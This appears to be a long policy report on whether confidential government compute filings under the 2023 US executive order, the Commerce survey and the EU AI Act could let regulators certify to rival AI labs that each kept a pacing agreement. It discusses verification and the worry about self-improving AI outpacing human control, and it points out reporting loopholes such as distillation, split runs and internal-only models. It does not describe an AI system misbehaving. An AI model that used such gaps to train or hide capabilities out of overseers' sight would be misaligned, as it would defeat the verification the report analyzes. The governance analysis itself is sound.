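# Could governments' confidential reports on AI training compute assure rival developers that each is keeping its promises?

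## What a rival needs to know, and what a compute report can tell it

Companies that build large AI models measure the size of a training run, the process that turns raw data into a working model, by its training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out during the run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and several American rules set one of 10^26 FLOP.

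Governments have asked developers for information around these thresholds. A compute report is a filing in which a developer tells a public authority how much compute it used to train a model, or that the compute passed a threshold. Most of these reports stay confidential because developers keep the figure secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said on 4 December 2026 that AI laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

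An authority that collects compute reports may therefore know things about each developer that its rivals do not. If rival companies promised to keep their training runs under a common limit, the authority could in principle tell each company whether the others had kept the promise, without disclosing any figures. Whether this would work depends on what a company needs to believe about its rivals before it will limit its own training, and how much of that a compute report can show.

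### Why developers who want a limit may refuse it alone

A pacing agreement is a promise among rival developers to limit how fast or at what scale they develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as coordinated commitments to slow capability development until safety research catches up. One form would be a shared cap on training compute. The idea gained support inside the industry in 2026. That July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their central worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement did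 not ask any company to slow down immediately.

Appeals to individual conscience had already failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident that the others would follow.

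This can happen even among developers who all want the limit. In a small example, two developers each choose whether to keep or break it, and neither can see the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case, on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | 4 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the limit | 3 | 2 |

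This developer most prefers that both sides keep the limit (4), followed by breaking it while the rival keeps it (3), both breaking it (2), and keeping it while the rival breaks it (0). Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival keeping the promise. Keeping the limit is worth 4p on average, and breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping the limit is better only when 4p exceeds 2 + p, so p must be above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep the promise will break a limit that both of them want, and a rival that reasons the same way will break it too.

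Mutual assurance means that each party justifiably believes the others are keeping the promise, and believes it strongly enough to keep the promise too. This is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose that one cheat is enough to spoil the agreement, that rivals decide independently, and that a developer is 90% sure each one is keeping the promise. It can then be about 73% sure that three rivals are all doing so, but only about 66% sure of four, which falls short of the two-thirds bar.

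Better information does not always solve the problem. If the payoff for cheating on a faithful rival rises from 3 to 5, a developer does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used that name for the laboratories' position in July 2026. With these payoffs, a developer certain that its rivals were faithful would still cheat, unless they could catch it early enough to take away most of the gain.

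*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the same problem for AI companies. It lists five conditions that each make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. High trust raises p. A larger shared gain from cooperation raises the 4, and a smaller loss from cooperating alone raises the 0. A smaller advantage from cheating lowers the 3, and a heavier shared loss when everyone cheats lowers the 2. Trustworthy reports that rivals are complying raise trust directly. They also reduce the advantage from cheating if they arrive soon enough for the others to respond.

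### Anthropic's conditional offer

Which of the two games the developers are playing depends on their preferences, and Anthropic has made a public claim about its own. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement. They wrote that, once systems for checking a slowdown existed, the company would expect to slow or temporarily halt its own work, provided that its leading competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". Taken at face value, this places Anthropic in the game where developers lack assurance about each other.

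In Favaro and Clark's view, one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who leads. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They thought this would be harder than past arms control because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. They added that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

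The offer should be discounted somewhat, because "We expect that we would" is only a company's prediction of its own conduct and binds nobody. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing only a week earlier, which led some observers to suspect that it was trying to stir up hype. The newsletter Tech Trenches makes a more damaging criticism in *Same Song, New Ticker*, arguing that a company never has to keep a pledge that depends on every rival doing the same, since one of them never will. Anthropic's position has also narrowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still argued for slowing down. The June statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a limit than a halt.

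In the same essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei argued that only a law could secure wide compliance.

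This six-week delay is some evidence that a laboratory may slow down alone, although the sacrifice is small. It also shows how little a unilateral step can assure rivals. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day the run begins. The newsletter accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even so, a competitor deciding whether to delay its own run has only Anthropic's account to rely on.

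### The certificate and the figure behind it

A rival in this position needs to know reliably whether Anthropic has kept a specific promise over a specific period. It does not need to know how large Anthropic's run is. A compliance certificate is a statement by a body with access to confidential data that a named developer has or has not kept a defined promise.

A certificate is attractive because it can assure rivals that a developer complied without showing them the evidence. Verification builds confidence in an agreement, but it can also expose sensitive information to whoever does the verifying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on international coordination, describes the research task as revealing as little as possible without losing too much information about compliance. A certificate that a developer stayed under 10^26 FLOP gives its rivals only an upper bound. The protection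 weakens if the authority certifies against many limits, because rivals who learn that a company is under 10^26 but over 5 × 10^25 know its figure to within a factor of two.

Others have proposed intermediaries of this kind. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, preferred outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and he called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Compute reports are cheaper where an authority already holds the data. But using an intermediary does not remove the legal danger, because US antitrust law may treat a promise among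 competitors to hold back development as an illegal restriction of output.

### From chips to FLOP

A developer with 100,000 chips could break a compute limit of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a limit of 10^25 in just under 3 days, if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Training compute equals the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip sustains per second, multiplied by the number of seconds. Together, the 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds.

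The chip rate is an assumption, and the training time is inversely proportional to it. If each chip sustains half that rate, the run to 10^26 operations takes 58 days. With 10,000 chips at the original rate, it takes about 290 days.

The calculation shows why a rival cannot tell from a competitor's data centres whether it has done a large training run. A company with 100,000 chips could pass 10^26 within a month, but the same chips might have spent that month answering customers' queries or running hundreds of small experiments. The company's internal records show how the chips were used, so a filing drawn from those records could be useful.

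Reporting also needs to be fast, because a run of this size takes only 29 days. If the authority learned of training runs once a quarter, a developer could complete three such runs between filings. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on agreements between states, argues that verification stabilises an agreement by making it hard for the first defector to build a large lead. It also concedes that an agreement that relies on verification may at first look less stable, because the parties find it easier to defect suddenly. A compute limit has that weakness because it leaves the chips in place. Certificates that arrived months late would show developers who had cheated but do little to reduce what the cheat had gained.

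### Five tests

Whether a reporting regime could support a compliance certificate depends on the answers to five questions, which are the same for US federal, EU and US state regimes.

The authority may never receive the compute figure. A law can use compute to decide which developers must produce safety documents without collecting the number, and a developer may report only that a run has passed a legal threshold. If developers promised to stay under 5 × 10^26 operations and the authority knows only which runs exceeded 10^26, it cannot certify that those runs stayed under the promised limit.

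The reporting duty may not reach every relevant rival. Confidence in a group falls with each uncertain member, as the arithmetic above showed, and the developer that the others fear most may be outside the authority's jurisdiction. Any single government would find it hard to meet Favaro and Clark's requirement of several laboratories in several countries.

A compute report begins as a developer's own statement, so an authority that certifies compliance without checking the report adds its reputation to the claim but no evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which again concerns states, argues that verification allows parties that distrust each other to coordinate. A certificate can do that for developers only if the authority can inspect their records and punish false ones.

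*Does the figure track the promised conduct?* Developers may promise something other than a cap on compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before later training teaches it to write code or solve problems. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Two developers can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute, so a compute report could not show whether either had kept such a promise. A compute total also would not show when a run began, which was the subject of Anthropic's delay.

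*Disclosure.* The confidentiality rules that persuade companies to file may forbid officials to tell rivals even whether a company has kept its promise. A developer might remove this obstacle, unlike the others, by consenting to the release, and it has a reason to consent if it wants its rivals to believe it. A developer that has broken its promise has no such reason, so its rivals would learn something from a refusal.

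### Where matters stand

No AI regulator appears to issue compliance certificates to rival developers, though the evidence is indirect. In June Anthropic wrote of verification systems as still to be built, and the employees' July statement described a world that "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. Neither is a survey of regulators, and an official could privately assure a company without leaving much public trace.

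Governments set up compute reporting to inform themselves. The American executive order of October 2023 had developers report to the federal government, and the AI Act has them notify the European Commission. That purpose did not require the drafters to decide what competitors should be told. The wording of each regime determines how far an authority could use the filings to assure rival developers about each other.

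## The 2023 US executive order and the Commerce Department's survey

American compute reporting began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most capable AI models and from anyone who held a very large computing cluster. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but left in place the statute on which Biden had relied. The order brought the federal government closer than any other measure to the data that a compliance certificate would need.

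### Who had to report, and what

The order covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The term means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. One example in the definition is making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

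A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. Biden told Commerce to write technical conditions for deciding which models qualified. Until it did, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and its physical and digital security. They had to report who owned and possessed a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the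 model's ability to copy itself.

This list does not include the total compute of a training run. The order used compute to decide who had to report. Commerce could have asked for the figure as part of the information on training, but it was not required to.

The order did require a figure for computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, for machines in a single data centre joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. Running at that maximum, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

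A cluster's capacity also limits how much computation its owner can have done with it. In a 90-day quarter, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold can perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. If developers had promised to keep each run under 10^27, an authority could have confirmed from the hardware alone that a company with one such cluster had not broken the promise within the quarter. This check would not work for a limit of 10^26. A company would be certain to comply only if all its machines together peaked below about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second, and clusters that small fell far below that threshold.

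The order also reached some foreign developers indirectly. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reports would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run.

### The survey and the rule that never took effect

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The survey collected information only once. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule that would have made reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024).

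The proposal would have required a company to email the Bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that it had under way or planned within the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and 7 days to answer requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm that for seven more quarters.

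The questions had to cover the order's topics, but the Bureau could add others. Under the draft, a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) would count as training. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on compliance.

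The leading developers did not oppose reporting in principle. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every quarter, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. That limit would have made it hard to use the filings to reassure competitors.

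Bullock thought the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Bureau had not made the rule final by then, and the quarterly reports never began. There appears to be no public account of what Commerce did with the survey answers. If it still holds them, the secrecy rules described below still protect them, because those rules come from a statute that the revocation did not repeal.

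### What the Bureau could have vouched for

If the rule had taken effect and several developers had promised to keep every training run below 10^26 operations, the quarterly notices alone would have given the Bureau a basis for certifying compliance, because any company that crossed that limit would have had to file one. For a higher limit, the Bureau would have needed the compute total, which it could have requested in its follow-up questions. For a lower limit, it would have had no information with which to certify compliance, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26.

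The Bureau's draft also left a gap in how it counted compute. Biden's interim rule applied to the compute used to train a model, while the draft applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it by trial and error. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but the developer could argue that these were two runs and that neither had to be reported.

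The rule would have covered the main American developers. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training in China on its own machines. If that company had rented American servers, the cloud regulations might have revealed the training run, though not necessarily its size.

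The Bureau had more legal power to check companies' answers than it planned to use. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the rule, allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The proposal relied on written questions and did not mention routine inspections. A certificate issued under it would therefore have rested mainly on a company's own answers, backed by the threat of penalties. It would have been more reliable than a press release, because lying to a federal agency is a crime, but less reliable than an audit.

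Quarterly notices would have been too slow for a 29-day run. If a company had decided on and begun such a run on 16 April, it would have ended in mid-May, but the next notice was not due until 15 July, and the Bureau might not have had answers to its questions until mid-August.

The duty to report plans was more useful, because a company that meant to exceed the limit had to declare the run as much as six months ahead or conceal it from a federal agency. Even so, the notice would not have shown a delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026. A notice due on 15 October covers plans up to 15 April, so it would include a run whether the company planned to start it in November or January. The Bureau would have had to ask for the start date, then ask again later to learn whether it had changed.

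### Section 705 and its expiry date

Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 allows the President to obtain whatever information is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This explicitly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, a term Congress has since widened to include homeland security, energy production and space.

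Presidents had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries. Bullock notes that the Bureau studied the AI industry in 1994. Quarterly reporting with no end date was new, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that Biden was using an emergency statute outside an emergency. President George H. W. Bush had already warned in 1992 that peacetime use of section 705 would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. Bullock accepts that such objections may work politically but thinks they are legally weak. The Act does not limit a survey to a single occasion, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

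Bullock's reading seems right about collecting information, but certifying compliance to rivals is harder to fit within the Act. The Bureau said it needed the rule to know which companies could supply advanced models to the defence industry, and whether those models were safe and secure. It also mentioned that the government might act to stimulate the development of such models. An administration would have to argue that slower development serves the national defence before it could use the same power to support a pacing agreement.

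Congress must also renew the power regularly. Four provisions of the Act are permanent, including section 708, which allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision. Section 705 expires with the rest of the Act, as it did on 30 September 2025. Congress revived the Act that November and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

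In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap funding law that also renewed the government's powers under the Defense Production Act, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The powers now probably expire on 11 December 2026, when the stopgap funding ends, because a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) listed the Act's extension among others that ran to that date. The administration has kept using the Act. Trump invoked it for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026), and in November Newsroom America carried a Department of War announcement that the Bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers.

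Section 705 was still available in the autumn of 2026, but it had lapsed for about six weeks in 2025. During a gap that long, a developer could finish a 29-day training run while the government had no power under the Act to demand a report about it. Developers who relied on section 705 for assurance would have to worry about whether Congress would renew it on time, as well as about each other.

### Whether an official could lawfully answer yes or no

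If the Bureau again held compute reports and a developer's rivals asked whether that developer had stayed under an agreed limit, the official handling the question would first have to consider section 705's confidentiality clause. The clause forbids disclosing information that the President deems confidential, or for which the filer has requested confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. A wilful breach can lead to a fine and up to a year in prison. The Bureau's regulations treat all the answers it collects under section 705 as confidential, so a developer does not have to request confidential treatment.

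Rivals might try to obtain the filings under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 4 allows an agency to refuse if the records contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Training compute fits that description well, since laboratories keep it secret and the Bureau promised to protect it. But Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold records and does not require it to do so.

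The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose information about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations that they learned through their work, unless a law authorises the disclosure. The ban covers disclosure "in any manner or to any extent". Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers. So when Exemption 4 allows officials to withhold a compute figure, the Trade Secrets Act normally requires them to withhold it.

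The official would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that a bare "yes" discloses nothing because it contains no figure. Even a "yes" gives rivals an upper bound on the company's training compute, which the official knows only from the confidential filing. A "no" reveals more, because rivals would learn that the company trained on a larger scale than it had promised. An official who gave either answer without permission would risk prosecution.

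When a group is small, reporting on it as a whole can still reveal whether individual parties complied. If the Bureau announces that all three parties to an agreement kept it, it has in effect certified each of them. If it announces that someone broke the agreement, each party that kept it knows that one of the other two did not. If there are only two parties, the one that kept the agreement knows that the other broke it.

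The President could lift section 705's restriction by finding that withholding the information harms the national defence, and that finding would probably also provide the legal authority the Trade Secrets Act requires. But a new president could reverse the finding and undermine any agreement that depended on it, as happened to the reporting duty itself in January 2025.

The developer's consent is a better solution. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act protect a company's secrets for the company's benefit, so a company that agrees to a limited release has little ground to object when officials make it. Section 705 is less clear, because its confidentiality clause has no explicit exception for consent. A developer can choose not to request confidential treatment, but the Bureau treats every answer as confidential anyway, so Commerce would probably have to lift that protection for the certificate.

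More simply, the Bureau could send the certificate to the developer, which could then pass it on. Telling a company about its own filing reveals nothing to anyone else, and the secrecy rules do not stop a company from sharing its own information.

Much would depend on when the developers consented. If each decided after the period had ended, a refusal would not prove cheating, because an honest company might also decline on its lawyers' advice. The developers could instead consent when they made the promise, agreeing in advance to the release of either answer. A developer facing a "no" might then try to withdraw its consent and ask a court to block the release. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that companies can seek judicial review of an agency's decision to disclose their information, and such a case could easily last longer than the training run in dispute.

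Section 705 gives the Bureau power to collect information, but no duty to check a private agreement among the companies that supplied it, even if those companies consent.

### What the federal government collects now

Trump's own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, does not require compute reports. Signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it concerns cyber capabilities, meaning a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. It directed officials to build a classified set of benchmarks for these capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to do this and to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before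 releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

This arrangement is of almost no use for checking a promise about training compute. The government receives no compute figure, and it learns about a model close to its release, when the training is largely over. Developers can also decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so. It mentions in the same analysis that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which could make other companies cautious about volunteering theirs.

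The 2026 order improves on the 2024 survey in one respect, because officials can test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. Such tests could support a different kind of promise, for instance that no developer will release a model above a certain level of cyber capability without agreed safeguards. But the benchmarks are classified, so developers might have to promise to respect a threshold that not all of them could see.

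The rules on disclosure are also ambiguous. Officials must follow confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements for the models they receive, but the order also tells them to share their capability assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Read broadly, that phrase could include a model's competitors, but it more probably means the company that built the model, and perhaps researchers who work on testing. Since an executive order cannot override the Trade Secrets Act, an official who wanted to tell a rival about a named company's model would still be wise to get that company's consent.

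Congress could require more, but has little time left in its current term. One pending bill, H.R. 6356, would make testing compulsory for certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency and security testing. H.R. 6356 and the Frontier Act, a July 2026 bill, will lapse unless they become law before the term ends. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Passage before then looks unlikely, as the list of year-end business in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) has headings for government funding, defence, farming and health care, but none for AI.

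Congress could solve the secrecy problem with a short provision authorising an agency to tell the parties to an approved agreement whether each had kept it. The Trade Secrets Act would not bar such a disclosure, because the law would have authorised it. The agency would still need the compute totals, staff to check them, and reports more often than once a quarter.

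## Notifications to the European Commission under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they train a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission expects each notice to state how many operations the company has used or plans to use, a number the American order never required. The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break it.

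### What a developer files, and when

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold, and its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described it in May 2026 as under review. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would stop receiving notifications about most training runs between the two values.

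The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies allocate chips to a large run in advance, so they usually know whether it will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. The two-week period begins if the estimate is above the threshold; otherwise, the company must monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above it.

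The AI Act's two-week deadline requires notice much sooner than the quarterly reporting in the American draft. If a developer completes its estimate on 15 April and starts a 29-day run the next day, its notice is due by 29 April, before the run is half finished. The American notice would have been due on 15 July. A developer that crossed the threshold unexpectedly could still perform another 4.8 × 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips before its notice was due.

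The notice should give the compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company reached it. The Commission can compare this estimate with any limit above 10^25 that developers might choose, which it could not do if they reported only that they had crossed a threshold.

The notified figure can go out of date, however. A company might notify the Commission of a planned run of 6 × 10^25 operations and then extend it to 1.5 × 10^26. Article 52 requires notice when a model crosses the threshold, and this model had already crossed it, so the article does not clearly require a second notice. The Commission would have to ask for the new figure. Companies must keep their technical documentation up to date and provide it on request, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources as part of that documentation.

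A company can also argue in its notice that its model does not belong in the class. It can try to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk for another reason, but the Commission does not accept safety measures as one. The company's duties continue until it learns that the Commission has accepted its argument.

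If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can place the model in the class itself and fine the company. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

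### How the Commission counts operations

Developers who promise to respect a common limit need to count compute in the same way. The guidelines supply a shared method, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Their general rule is that a company should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but some of the exclusions are large.

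| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later fine-tuning | Tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces), including samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the company merges into the new one or starts from | Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one |
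| Any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Exploratory research that improves the model only by teaching researchers something |

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining begins, even after release, as work on the same model. This prevents a developer from counting pretraining and later improvement as two separate runs, which the American draft might have allowed.

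Distillation leaves a larger gap. A company could train a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations and use it to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^25. The notice for the smaller model would count the operations used to train it and to generate any private data from the parent, but not the parent's own 2 × 10^26. The company would have to file a separate notice for the parent if it planned to sell it, but might not have to if it kept the parent in-house.

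The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company, knowing this, added 2.9 × 10^25. The total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, yet the second company would not have to notify the Commission. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, which is likely when laboratories keep such figures secret, the threshold would fall to a third of 10^25, and it would have to notify the Commission. The exemption does not apply to a contractor working on the original developer's behalf, because the contractor's compute counts as the developer's own.

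Companies may choose how to estimate compute. One method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. The guidelines list the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of these chips running for 20 days at 40% of their peak perform about 6.8 × 10^25 operations. The other method starts from the model's design. For some large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains.

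Either way, the company must believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough for a regulator deciding which models deserve attention, but it can be too loose for a certificate. If a developer reports 9 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, so the Commission could not be sure that the developer had stayed under 10^26. It could be sure only if the reported figure was no higher than about 7.7 × 10^25. A figure above about 1.43 × 10^26 would show a breach even with the largest permitted error.

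A certificate based on these filings would work for a limit on compute per model, but not for a promise about start dates or pretraining loss, because developers do not have to include either in the notice. It would not establish whether a limit on compute holds back capabilities.

### Models and companies outside the duty

According to AGORA's copy of the *EU AI Act*, the law applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Chinese developer that trains in China on its own machines must notify the Commission if it offers a systemic-risk model to European customers, even if it releases the model's weights openly. The American draft rule would not have covered this developer.

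A developer can avoid the duty to notify by staying out of the European market. It can also supply a model to another company elsewhere and clearly prohibit its use in the EU. If that company sells a product containing the model in Europe anyway, the European Commission treats the seller as the responsible provider. The original developer then has no duty to notify, even though it knows the compute figure better than anyone else.

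The law is less clear about unreleased models. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model makes a similar exception. Yet under the guidelines, a company should estimate its compute before pretraining and, if the estimate passes the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks, even if release is months away. The Commission appears to reconcile the two by considering the company's intentions, since it expects notice from companies that train "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company could still argue that Article 2 exempts its unfinished model, and a court might have to decide.

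Models that a company uses only internally are an even harder case. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's earlier question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), exempts some purely internal uses, but not for systemic-risk models. This suggests that a company could not always hide a very large model by declining to sell it.

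But the document discusses models that a company builds into its own AI system and then sells or "puts into service", which the Act defines as supply to a user or "for own use in the Union". A laboratory that used a new model only in its American offices, to help its researchers design the next one, would probably fall outside that definition. It could also argue that such research is not essential to any product it currently sells. Favaro and Clark's concern about AI systems that build their successors applies to this kind of use. The absence of a notification to the Commission would therefore not assure a developer that its rivals had no better model in-house.

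Companies also have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission applies this grace period to the whole life of such a model and treats later training as part of the same model, so a company that kept improving an old model might not have to notify the Commission until the 2027 deadline. This gap would matter little to an agreement that covered only new pretraining runs.

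### A secret filing and a public list

Article 78 requires the Commission to keep what it learns from companies confidential. According to the guidelines, this duty protects intellectual property, business information and trade secrets, along with public safety and security. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, adds the effective enforcement of the Act and the integrity of legal proceedings. A compute figure very likely counts as confidential business information, and, as with the American filings, even a yes or no on whether a developer had kept to a limit would disclose something about the figure.

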